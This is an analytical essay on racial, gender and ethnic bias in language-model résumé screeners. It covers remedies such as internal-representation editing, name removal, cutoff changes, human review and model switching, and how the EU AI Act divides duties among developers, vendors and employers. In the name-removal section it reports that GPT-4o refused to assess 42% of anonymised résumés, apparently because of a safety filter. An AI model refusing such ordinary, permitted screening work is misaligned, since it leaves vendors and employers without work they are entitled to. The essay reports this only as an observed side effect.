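| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
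| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. The changes in acceptance rates are more concerning. Correcting bias can't fully explain them, though Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 58.6% of Black candidates, the group it favoured. Afterwards it accepted 67.0% of all candidates, so it had become more lenient. Mistral became stricter, accepting a smaller share of all candidates after the edit than of White candidates before it. An employer would therefore need to set a new cutoff after the edit.

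A remaining gap of 2.5 percentage points could also matter in a strict screener. If the screener passed 10% of one group and 7.5% of the other, the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.75.

The main practical obstacle is that the edit requires access to the model's weights, or at least control over its activations as it runs. A vendor that uses an open-weight model has this access, but a customer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT doesn't. The developer of a closed model could make the edit itself, and the vendor could check the effect with paired tests. Karvonen and Marks studied only bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women, so correcting a caste or age bias would require new directions and new tests.

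### Removing names, and the cues that remain

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used software to replace every name with a placeholder. This removed nearly all of the gender difference, but it could hardly have done otherwise, because the name was the only thing that differed between the men's and women's versions. Once it was gone, the two were the same text. (The models still gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs, with randomness set to its minimum.)

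GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to assess 42% of the résumés that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter. A vendor that removes names should therefore count refusals before and after doing so.

Real résumés contain many other cues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Models could identify both ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but not gender. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages only, about what guessing would give, and rose to 0.77 with activities and 0.98 with everything included.

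Across 18 models, résumés with cues typical of Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those with cues typical of Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. Some of the activities used as cues, such as membership of a robotics club, could suggest a useful skill. But when the researchers changed only the stated language, which none of the jobs required, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested.

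A vendor could delete this whole section of a résumé, but that would hide languages or activities that matter for some jobs. The wording elsewhere may also still reveal traits such as gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". On average, the models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

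In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers separated the two kinds of cue. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of the eight combinations of model and assigned role, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so removing them would have left the rest. The exact shares depend on the words the researchers chose, and some of these could reasonably affect pay, since a "technical lead" and a "people manager" may do different work. The study measured salary estimates, not interview decisions.

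Removing names is still worthwhile when names cause the bias, and an employer can do it without access to the model. The vendor should then test the anonymised résumés with different colleges, hobbies and wording. It will need to keep the original names somewhere secure so that the employer can contact the people it selects.

### Changing the cutoff or the question

An employer can reduce the effect of a small difference in scores by lowering its cutoff. In the earlier example with normal curves, passing 50% of group A instead of 10% raised the selection rate ratio from 0.84 to 0.92. With 1,000 applicants in each group, however, recruiters would have to read about 960 applications instead of 184. They should see the applications in random order, without scores, because working down a ranked list would bring back the strict cutoff.

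A vendor can also change what it asks the model to do. Tan and colleagues compared two methods. In one, the model chose between a résumé with personal details and the same résumé without them, and a fair model would choose each equally often. In the other, the model scored all 41 versions of a résumé separately, and a fair model would give them the same score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance from the fair result was 0.20 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores.

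This makes comparisons look much fairer, but in the second test a one-point difference between two scores counts as a failure. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was nearly the same with both methods, about 0.065 and 0.063, so these results give a vendor little reason to replace scores with comparisons.

Asking for reasons doesn't reliably help either. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, it removed Gemini's racial gap, but the gap returned when they added a rule to accept the top 10%. Tan and colleagues found that a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups with both methods, though some models improved. Asking for reasons can also make models less likely to hire a candidate, by 15% to 40% in Gerszberg and colleagues' tests. A vendor that adds an explanation to make its product more transparent also changes the product's decisions, so it needs to test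 them again.

Giving the model a detailed list of requirements, as in the Indian hiring study, may be more promising, but nobody has tested whether this corrects a screener already known to be biased.

### Human reviewers often follow the screener

Human review is already common in hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said their software rejected applicants without it. They tested whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and analysed 1,526 decisions about 16 jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for the next stage. Two White men and two men of another race were about equally well qualified, and the fifth man was clearly unsuitable. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations so that they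 could control how biased they were.

Participants had to choose an odd number of people, so they usually took two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
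| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the AI's rate of bias almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and resisted only a little when it was extreme. The recommendations sometimes strongly influenced even participants who called them poor or unimportant. Some participants first took an implicit association test, like those used in workplace bias training. This seemed to make them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit a racial stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

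The experiment may overstate how often recruiters follow a screener. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's advice as a tiebreaker, and they weren't responsible for the people they chose. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data was "almost impossible" to get. Still, a screener's bias tends to matter most in close decisions. The researchers argued in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve this problem.

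Review would probably work better if recruiters judged each application before they saw its score. Participants without AI advice showed little racial preference, though recruiters in a real company might. Reading every application this way would take up most of the time the screener saves, so an employer could do it only for a random sample and for everyone near the cutoff. Reviewers also need to read some rejected applications so that they can reverse mistaken rejections.

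### Changing the model or abandoning the use

Some models are less biased than others on a given task. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' baseline test, the preference for women's names was about five times as large in GPT-4o as in Llama 3.3 70B, relative to how much the differences varied. A vendor whose software works with several models may therefore be able to reduce the bias quickly by switching models.

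A good result in someone else's test is a poor basis for choosing a replacement model. Gemma-3 12B was one of the few models that came relatively close to the ideal when Tan and colleagues had it score résumés, but it had the second-largest racial gap in Karvonen and Marks's study when the prompt included details about Meta. Tan and colleagues also found that neither a model's size nor its developer was a reliable guide to its bias. A new model may also be biased against a group the old one treated fairly.

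If no remedy brings the gap within the limit the employer set before testing, the employer should stop using the screener for that decision. It could still use the software for narrower tasks, such as arranging interviews. Passing the test isn't enough to justify using the screener. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that a good result on their evaluation would not be enough to justify using a model in high-stakes decisions, because the model also has to do the job well and people may rely on it too much.

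Going back to human screening doesn't guarantee fairness. Keita and colleagues point out that in an experiment with 83,000 invented applications to US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the employer response rate by 2.1 percentage points. An employer that stops using an AI screener should therefore keep comparing selection rates by group.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Evidence | Limits |
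|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instruction | Vendor, or an employer that writes its own prompts | Worked in Tamkin and colleagues' simple tests, but little or not at all in later hiring tests | Depends on the wording, model and employer |
| Different fine-tuning data | Developer, or a vendor that fine-tunes | Large improvement in Wang and Russakovsky's image models, but almost none when Steed and colleagues balanced biographies | Needs suitable data, and equal numbers may not help |
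| Editing internal representations | Developer, or a vendor with an open-weight model | Gaps below 2.5 points in Karvonen and Marks's tests | Needs the weights, can change how strict the model is, and covers only the groups chosen |
| Removing names | Vendor or employer | Removes the bias if the name is the only cue | Models use languages, hobbies and wording instead, and may refuse edited résumés |
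| Lower cutoff | Employer | Raises the selection rate ratio in the worked example | More applications to read, and the gap can return if recruiters follow the ranking |
| Different question or request for reasons | Vendor | No consistent improvement in Tan and colleagues' tests | Can make the screener stricter |
| Human review | Employer | Participants largely copied biased advice in Wilson and colleagues' experiment | Reviewing without scores takes time, and reviewers may have biases too |
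| Different model | Vendor | Bias differs widely between models on the same task | Rankings change from one test to another |
| Abandoning the use | Employer | Ends the screener's influence on decisions | Loses the time saved, and human screening may also be biased |

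## Who should be responsible, and for what?

The organisation that finds a bias often can't remove it. An employer can lower its screener's cutoff or stop using the product, but the vendor writes the prompt, and only the developer can retrain a closed model. Being responsible can also mean having to look for the bias, correct it, explain a rejection to the applicant or pay for the harm. There are good reasons to make the employer answerable for the people it rejects, and also to give the vendor and the developer duties of their own, because they can do work that no employer can.

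*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats accountability as an arrangement in which one party must explain its conduct to another, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The paper uses "algorithmic supply chain" to mean the organisations whose systems together produce a result, such as the developer, vendor and employer behind a hiring screener. If a regulator holds the wrong one to account, that organisation may be unable to explain or correct the fault.

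### The case for deployers

The employer decides to use a language model to screen applicants, and the model becomes a danger to applicants only when someone screens them with it. The employer also sets the cutoff, and a strict one can turn a small gap in scores between groups into a low selection rate ratio.

The best reply is that the employer has to choose a product without seeing how it works. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a company buying an AI service may lack the expertise to tell which service suits its problem, or whether it needs one at all. Hiring is also an obvious use for a language model, so a developer that sells access to hiring vendors can't plausibly say that nobody foresaw this use.

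The employer knows who applies, whom it interviews and how its hires perform. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations this close to real use are well placed to find harms that arise there. But a firm that fills five posts a year may never have enough applicants to detect even a large gap between groups, though its vendor can pool data from similar jobs across clients.

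The employer also gains from the decision, since the screener saves its recruiters' time. A company that keeps the savings while other people suffer from the mistakes has little reason to be careful. The same reasoning applies to the developer. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI companies typically charge for each request that a customer's software sends, so the developer may earn a little from every résumé, including any that an employer screens unlawfully.

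It is also practical to hold the employer primarily responsible, because the applicant knows which employer rejected her but may never learn who built the screener. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would likewise leave the regulated organisation that uses a system primarily responsible, but would add duties for its suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation may not know about a risk because its suppliers keep it confidential or haven't noticed it themselves. A risk may also arise only when the suppliers' separate parts start working together.

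### The case for developers

If the fault lies in a closed model, an employer can detect it and perhaps work around it, but only the developer can examine the training data and weights or retrain the model. However, the developer can't tell from the data and weights which associations will matter, and removing one may make the model worse at another task. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model "de-biased" to avoid racially discriminatory language. It may no longer be able to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

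The benefit of retraining also depends on how the vendor has adapted the model. Biases seem to carry over more reliably into prompted models than into fine-tuned ones, so the case for correcting the pretrained model is stronger when a screener relies on prompting than when the vendor has fine-tuned it on an employer's past decisions.

One correction by the developer can reach every customer, which is a large advantage over hundreds of separate repairs, but it can also disrupt every customer's hiring at once. When Karvonen and Marks edited one model to remove bias, it accepted about a quarter more candidates. If a developer made a change like that without notice, employers would have more people to interview than they had planned for, and their earlier test results would no longer apply. A developer who is required to correct a model should therefore also be required to announce the correction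 and keep the old version available while customers retest.

Many deployers are also too small to test a screener properly. If designing a good paired test and checking its results took 100 hours of skilled work, 500 employers doing this separately would spend 50,000 hours, mostly repeating one another's work. But a single test by the developer would miss gaps that depend on the employer, such as those that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added a company's details to the prompt.

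This last argument is actually a reason to make the vendor responsible. The vendor can build the test once and run it with each client's advertisement and cutoff. It can also rewrite the prompt or switch models, which most of its clients can't. Some vendors are tiny themselves, and Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators should expect more of organisations with more resources. It is reasonable to expect less testing from a small vendor, but an applicant loses just as much when that vendor's product rejects her unfairly.

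### The fight over general-purpose AI in Europe

Companies and campaigners argued over many of these points while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, set strict requirements for high-risk uses, which largely did not apply to a model with no fixed use. Legislators then had to decide whether to cover what the EU calls general-purpose AI.

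OpenAI set out its position in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained and quoted in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. It described its safeguards and worried that the law might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Perrigo reported that Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use.

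The evidence partly supports the companies. A model's measured bias varies so much with the task, prompt and cutoff that a developer can't certify it as fair for every use. But that doesn't mean the developer should have no duties before anyone has chosen a use, since it can still test for common biases, publish the results and tell customers when the model changes. The companies also had an interest in the outcome, as Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that it had provided the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

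OpenAI also asked legislators not to treat every use in employment as high-risk, and gave drafting job descriptions as an example. That distinction is fair, since drafting an advertisement doesn't involve rejecting applicants. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that legislators later added an exemption close to what OpenAI wanted, for systems that merely aid human decisions. That exemption is harder to apply to a résumé screener, because people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed biased recommendations they were free to ignore.

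In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed some duties for the original providers of general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) criticised the Council for leaving the hard questions to the Commission and described an intense campaign by large technology companies to pass compliance on to "downstream deployers". The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is a partisan source, but its account of the companies' aims matches Perrigo's documents.

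The Council's text also let a developer avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), a brief that opposed this exception and had more than 50 signatories. One signatory was Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the 2019 report in which OpenAI had told users to scrutinise GPT-2 for themselves.

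Gebru and colleagues argued that a standard disclaimer would let large developers avoid responsibility and remove their incentive to check their models. They compared such a disclaimer to privacy notices, which usually leave people unaware of how companies use their data. Smaller companies would become liable for choices about data and design that only the developer had made. The brief named résumé screening as one of the high-risk tasks for which companies could adapt a general-purpose model, so this use was foreseeable by 2023.

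Their argument against disclaimers is persuasive, but their claim that the risks of these models "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer" is too strong. A vendor can remove names, change the model or, with open weights, edit its internal representations, and each of these has reduced bias in at least some experiments. Gebru and colleagues still considered deployers accountable for the context in which they use a model.

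Mozilla (2022) also wanted companies along the chain to share responsibility, but it feared that placing the full burden on those who publish open-source models would discourage safety research. Someone who puts a model online for free could meet a duty to document it, but not a duty to monitor customers, because they may never learn who uses the model.

In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a draft with a separate, shorter list of requirements for "foundation models", a category that OpenAI said it supported. Google was still objecting that October. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it warned against overlapping layers of obligations and argued that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk. Raman and colleagues make the same criticism of thresholds based on computing power, at least for fairness, because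 even a very simple model can discriminate in lending or hiring. They conclude that regulators should examine whole systems in use, which would bring more products under scrutiny.

### Engineers often place the duty elsewhere

Whatever the law says, the people who build the parts of an AI system need to see finding biases as partly their job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI developers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job.

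A researcher who worked on general methods compared himself to someone who made pipe-making equipment for a customer whose pipes ended up as gun barrels. An engineer who built machine translation demos didn't expect anyone to check them for bias. He thought the next engineer would know about the problem, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Even a technical lead who worked close to the customer, at a company that made virtual reality software for military clients, was relieved that program managers acted as "the buffer" between him and the users.

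Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that nobody needs to understand the whole. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but engineers also learn from it to treat other people's parts, and the effects of those parts, as outside their responsibility. Some of the people they interviewed had no time at work for ethical questions, and one team had a contractor write its first model card.

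The separation wasn't complete. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying people. Another quietly neglected a project after an engineer watched the client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would record their breaks as idle time. In both cases, the engineers acted because they could picture a particular use.

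The researchers found participants through contacts, referrals and paid recruitment, and finished before ChatGPT was released, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are today. But it explains why a warning in a model card may achieve little if every reader assumes the next person will act on it.

Widder and Nafus describe three possible responses. Engineers could keep the current division of work but add what they learn to a shared model card as the software changes hands. Companies could strengthen the links between them, for instance through contracts and tougher questions from customers. Or developers could give up general-purpose parts and build software with the people it will affect. In their example of the third approach, a team met with community health workers weekly for 19 months, then less often for another six, to create a patient intake form. Few employers would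 wait that long for a screener. The second approach suits hiring best, because an employer can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't answer its questions.

Even conscientious engineers are limited by what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a model was made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly blame another.

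Cobbe and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, though they concede that these reveal only one or two steps of the supply chain. For a simple résumé screener, two steps might be nearly enough, since the vendor deals with both the developer and the employer. This limit is a bigger obstacle if the vendor gets the model through a cloud company, or if an AI agent uses outside services that change from one applicant to the next.

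### One model can turn the same person away everywhere

Some harms are invisible to every employer even if each one tests carefully. Suppose an applicant applies to five employers, and each rejects 60% of its applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject her is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

If all five use the same screener with the same settings and it always gives her the same result, the chance that they all reject her is 0.6. Different prompts and cutoffs would put the real figure somewhere in between. Yet each employer's records would show 60% of applicants rejected in either case. The selection rate ratio could even be 1 for every group, because shared rejection can harm individuals without favouring any group.

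When many employers make the same mistake, it can shut a person out of an occupation rather than a single job. This is an argument for duties above the level of the employer. Raman and colleagues add that the same flawed inference could also affect that person in education and housing if those systems use the same model.

Some shared rejections are justified. Every hospital should turn down a surgeon without a licence, and some of the people in the pymetrics records who never got a recommendation may have been weak candidates. Shared rejections are objectionable when they come from shared errors, or from shared judgments on questions where reasonable employers would differ, such as how much a career break matters.

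An employer can't measure this because it never sees the other four decisions. Its vendor can, if the other employers are clients too. Only the developer can compare several vendors, but matching real people across them would mean searching customers' confidential data. It would be safer for the vendors to run the same invented résumés through their products and pool the results.

Someone would first have to know which products share a model. Raman and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose whom they supply, publicly or to a regulator, so that auditors can look for sectors that depend too heavily on one model. Companies may object that their customer lists are commercially sensitive. A confidential register would address most of that objection and still let auditors see where to look.

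### Contracts and usage policies can move the risk without reducing it

When something goes wrong, the contract often determines which company bears the loss. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that AI providers generally offered standard take-it-or-leave-it terms, at least to smaller customers. The providers disclaimed legal accountability for what happened when their services were used, and reserved the right to change or withdraw a service. A vendor could therefore bear the risk of a model that might change after the vendor had finished testing it.

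In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum observed that software companies similarly claimed strong property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for the damage those programs did. At that time customers kept the copies they bought, but a provider that runs an AI model on its own computers keeps control of it after the sale, which weakens the provider's case for denying responsibility for what the model does.

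A usage policy, the developer's rules for its customers, can forbid using the model to screen job applicants or allow it on certain conditions. A ban protects applicants only if the developer enforces it, and Cobbe and colleagues reported few, if any, checks on customers' identities or intentions. A warning alone may achieve even less. Whisper, for example, spread into clinics despite its developer's warning.

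The failure of a condition such as human review of each decision can be harder to notice. The vendor may pass the condition on to the employer, who passes it on to a recruiter with four minutes for each vacancy. Everyone has complied on paper, though the recruiter may just accept the screener's ranking. A better condition would require the employer to test how recruiters use the scores.

Documentation can shift risk in the same way. Raman and colleagues say that model cards have become common, but that researchers still don't understand well how a developer's choices affect fairness in later applications. A vendor can therefore treat a published bias score as a warning, but can't tell from it what to expect. Knowing which version the developer tested, with what settings, and which groups and languages it left out would help the vendor more. Model cards can't cover the instructions that other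 companies add later. Neumann and Singh note that open weights don't solve this problem either, because the software around an open model may remain secret.

The fairest contract would assign each risk to the party that can reduce it. The vendor would be responsible for the configuration it tested, and the employer for a cutoff it changed afterwards. The developer would be responsible for changing a model it had promised to keep stable. A small employer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, which is one reason to set minimum duties by law.

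A contract can decide whether the vendor or the employer pays, but it doesn't bind the applicant, who never signed it. Courts may also look beyond its wording. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to who was actually in control than to the roles companies assigned themselves.

### A proposal to disclose and test

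Raman and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for dividing the work. They define a "provider" as any organisation that makes a general-purpose model available to others, including a site that hosts other people's models. A "deployer" is any organisation that builds a model into an application, such as the vendor of a résumé screener or an employer that builds its own.

Providers would have to disclose whom they supply, and also study how their training decisions affect bias later on. Those that can't afford the research would have to reveal enough for outsiders to do it. Deployers would disclose what they use the model for, which social groups their users belong to, and how the system adapts its answers to each person. They would also test the system before and after launch, with real and artificial data, and let outsiders test it too. Some of this information would go only to auditors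 or regulators.

The proposal sets no limit on unequal results, such as a minimum selection rate ratio of 0.8. Raman and colleagues argue that nobody can choose the right limit for a model without knowing how it will be used. This makes sense for the developer, but the use is known once a vendor sells a product for screening applicants. Raman and colleagues accept that laws for a particular field might set such limits. They also focus on the groups that users belong to, but the people at risk from a screening product are applicants, so the disclosure would need adjusting for hiring.

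They assign providers mostly indirect duties, partly because the evidence on bias transfer is uncertain. The experiments with prompting suggest that this uncertainty is a weaker justification for keeping those duties indirect when the vendor does not change the model's weights.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure doesn't correct anything by itself. It can also do harm, for example if a record of which users are noncitizens reaches someone who would misuse it, and heavy paperwork could favour the largest companies. To limit these risks, they propose keeping sensitive data separate, collecting as little as possible and asking less of small deployers. The proposal is best understood as a way of finding out who should act, but someone else still has to make those parties do it.

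### What can end users fairly be expected to notice?

A recruiter sees one application at a time, and usually only those near the top of the list. Suppose the screener passes 50% of men and 40% of women, and the recruiter somehow learns the results for 20 of each. On average, 10 men and 8 women would pass. But in about 32% of such samples, at least as many women as men would pass by chance, so even an attentive recruiter could easily see nothing wrong.

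Other faults are visible in a single answer. A doctor who was in the room can recognise an invented symptom in a transcript, and it is fair to expect her to read the transcript before signing it. She can't be expected to discover that the software makes more mistakes with patients who have aphasia, because that requires comparing many patients, which the employer or hospital has to do.

Raman and colleagues argue that systems that let users report harmful incidents can catch serious, obvious failures, but that people often don't realise when a subtle and widespread bias has affected them.

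Recruiters still have duties. They can form a view of an application before looking at its score, report scores that make no sense, and read some of the rejected applications if the employer gives them time. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot without telling anyone has more responsibility, because she decided to use it for this purpose and wrote the prompt herself. Even then, the employer should have told its staff which tools they may use.

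It would be unfair to hold the recruiter responsible for a pattern she had no way of seeing. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of why nobody is held responsible for harm from AI, covers automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it) and the shifting of responsibility onto end users. The two can occur together, as when an employer pressures recruiters to work quickly, encourages them to trust the ranking, and then blames them for trusting it.

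### The résumé screener, party by party

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it must tell the next party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the weights and its own test results | The model, how long each version stays available, and which uses it allows | Tell the vendor the exact version, the tests and their settings, the groups left out, and any coming change |
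| Vendor (integrator) | The prompt, what each part of the product passes on, and scores across its clients | The prompt, the fine-tuning data, the documents and the choice of model | Tell the employer the configuration, the paired-test results, the selection rate ratio at each possible cutoff, and every update |
| Employer (deployer) | Its applicants, interviews and hires, and recruiters' decisions | The job advertisement, the cutoff, how recruiters use the scores, and whether to use the screener at all | Tell recruiters what the score measures and where it is weak, and tell applicants that software screened them and how to ask for a review |
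| Recruiter (end user) | The applications and scores she opens | Her own decisions | Tell the employer about strange scores and about any tools she uses on her own initiative |

Companies that find a bias also have to report it back up the chain. Suppose an employer's paired tests show that the screener marks down applicants with a career break, most of whom are women. The employer can suspend the screener that day, and should then send the test cases to the vendor. The vendor runs them through each part of the product and finds the fault in the scoring model. It changes the prompt, warns its other clients and reports the fault to the developer. If several vendors send similar reports, the developer has good reason to change the model itself, after which each vendor has to test its product again.

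In the meantime, the employer has to reconsider the applicants the screener has already rejected, because only the employer has their applications and the jobs to offer.

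## How does European Union law divide the duties?

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the developer, the vendor and the employer, roughly according to what each controls. But most of the duties on bias in hiring won't apply until 2 December 2027, and the Act sets no limit on how unequal a screener's results may be. It also gives rejected applicants no right to compensation, so they must rely mainly on older equality and data protection laws.

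### Both the developer and the vendor are "providers"

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The developer of a general-purpose model and the vendor of a résumé screener built on that model are therefore both providers, though the Act also calls the vendor a "downstream provider". The employer is a deployer because it uses the screener under its own authority. If the employer builds its own screener, it is a provider as well.

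The vendor and employer have extensive duties because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated ranking tools as an example and warns that AI may perpetuate historical discrimination. The Act exempts some systems in the listed fields, such as those that perform only narrow procedural tasks. But in the Commission's example, a system that evaluates candidates and affects which of them employers see can't use the exemption. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself make such a system exempt, according to the summary of the Commission's draft guidelines in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

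| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties that bear on bias | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and vendors | 2 August 2025 |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Examine data for bias, reduce it, and give the employer instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversee and monitor the screener, check the input data it controls, and tell applicants about the screener | 2 December 2027 |
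| Recruiter | No separate role | Carry out the oversight that the employer assigns | – |

Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Supervision is also divided between the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most hiring products and the employers that use them. The AI Office also supervises the screener if the same company or corporate group makes both the screener and the model.

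### The developer documents the model

Article 53 requires the developer to give vendors enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The developer must also keep records of training, testing and evaluation for regulators. Those records must include methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, but the Act's minimum list of information for vendors doesn't mention these methods. A vendor could therefore receive everything on that list without learning which groups or languages the developer had checked.

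Article 53 doesn't require the developer to test how its model treats job applicants. Developers of the most advanced models have a further duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to fundamental rights that spreads through many products. A regulator would probably struggle to apply this duty to ordinary hiring bias, even if several screeners built on one model reject the same applicants. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate.

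Developers that publish a model's weights and other details under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25 may partly fill this gap. It requires the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs. Open-source suppliers are exempt from this requirement, except when they supply general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement if it posts a model online and doesn't know who downloads it.

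### The vendor examines the data

*Article 10* (old and new wording at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the vendor to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the place and setting of use, so a vendor selling in Portugal couldn't rely on American names alone. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a screener that learns from its own shortlists.

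These rules are a better fit for a vendor that trains a model than for one that only writes prompts, because the second vendor has probably never seen the pretraining data. For systems developed without training, Article 10 covers only the testing data, but it doesn't make clear whether this limit applies when another company trained the model. In either case, the vendor has to examine its test data. This may be more useful than examining the training data, since Steed and colleagues found that balancing the training data by gender hardly changed the gaps. Article 13 also requires the vendor's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

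A vendor that fine-tunes a model could also become the provider of a new general-purpose model and take on the duties in Article 53. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says fine-tuning doesn't automatically have this effect. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, gives the threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

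Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the vendor fine-tunes it once on 100,000 résumés of 1,000 tokens each. For the same model, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens:

share of the original computing power = 100 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1/150,000

This is 1/50,000 of the threshold, yet the model could still learn an employer's past discrimination from the résumés. But the threshold matters less in hiring, because the vendor, as the provider of a high-risk system, is already responsible for the finished screener.

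### The employer oversees and monitors the screener

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the screener, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it is using the screener, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the screener endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the screener and inform the vendor and the authorities. The Act defines a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights as a "serious incident", so the employer would have to report unlawful discrimination immediately.

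The monitoring duty depends on the vendor's instructions. If those instructions don't mention comparing selection rates by group, an employer could arguably comply without comparing them. The employer must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as it controls the data. Although the employer controls the job advertisement, it can't decide who applies.

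Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital would therefore need an assessment for its tool for screening nursing applicants, but a supermarket chain with far more applicants would not. The hospital would have to describe the groups the tool could affect, the risks to them, and its plans for oversight and complaints, then send the results to the authorities.

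The hospital may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the vendor. This saves work, but the earlier assessment could miss a gap that depends on the hospital's own prompt or applicants. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, so member states' authorities can examine public uses more rigorously. By contrast, the paper regards the duties of high-risk system providers as fully harmonised across the EU.

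### An employer can take on the vendor's duties

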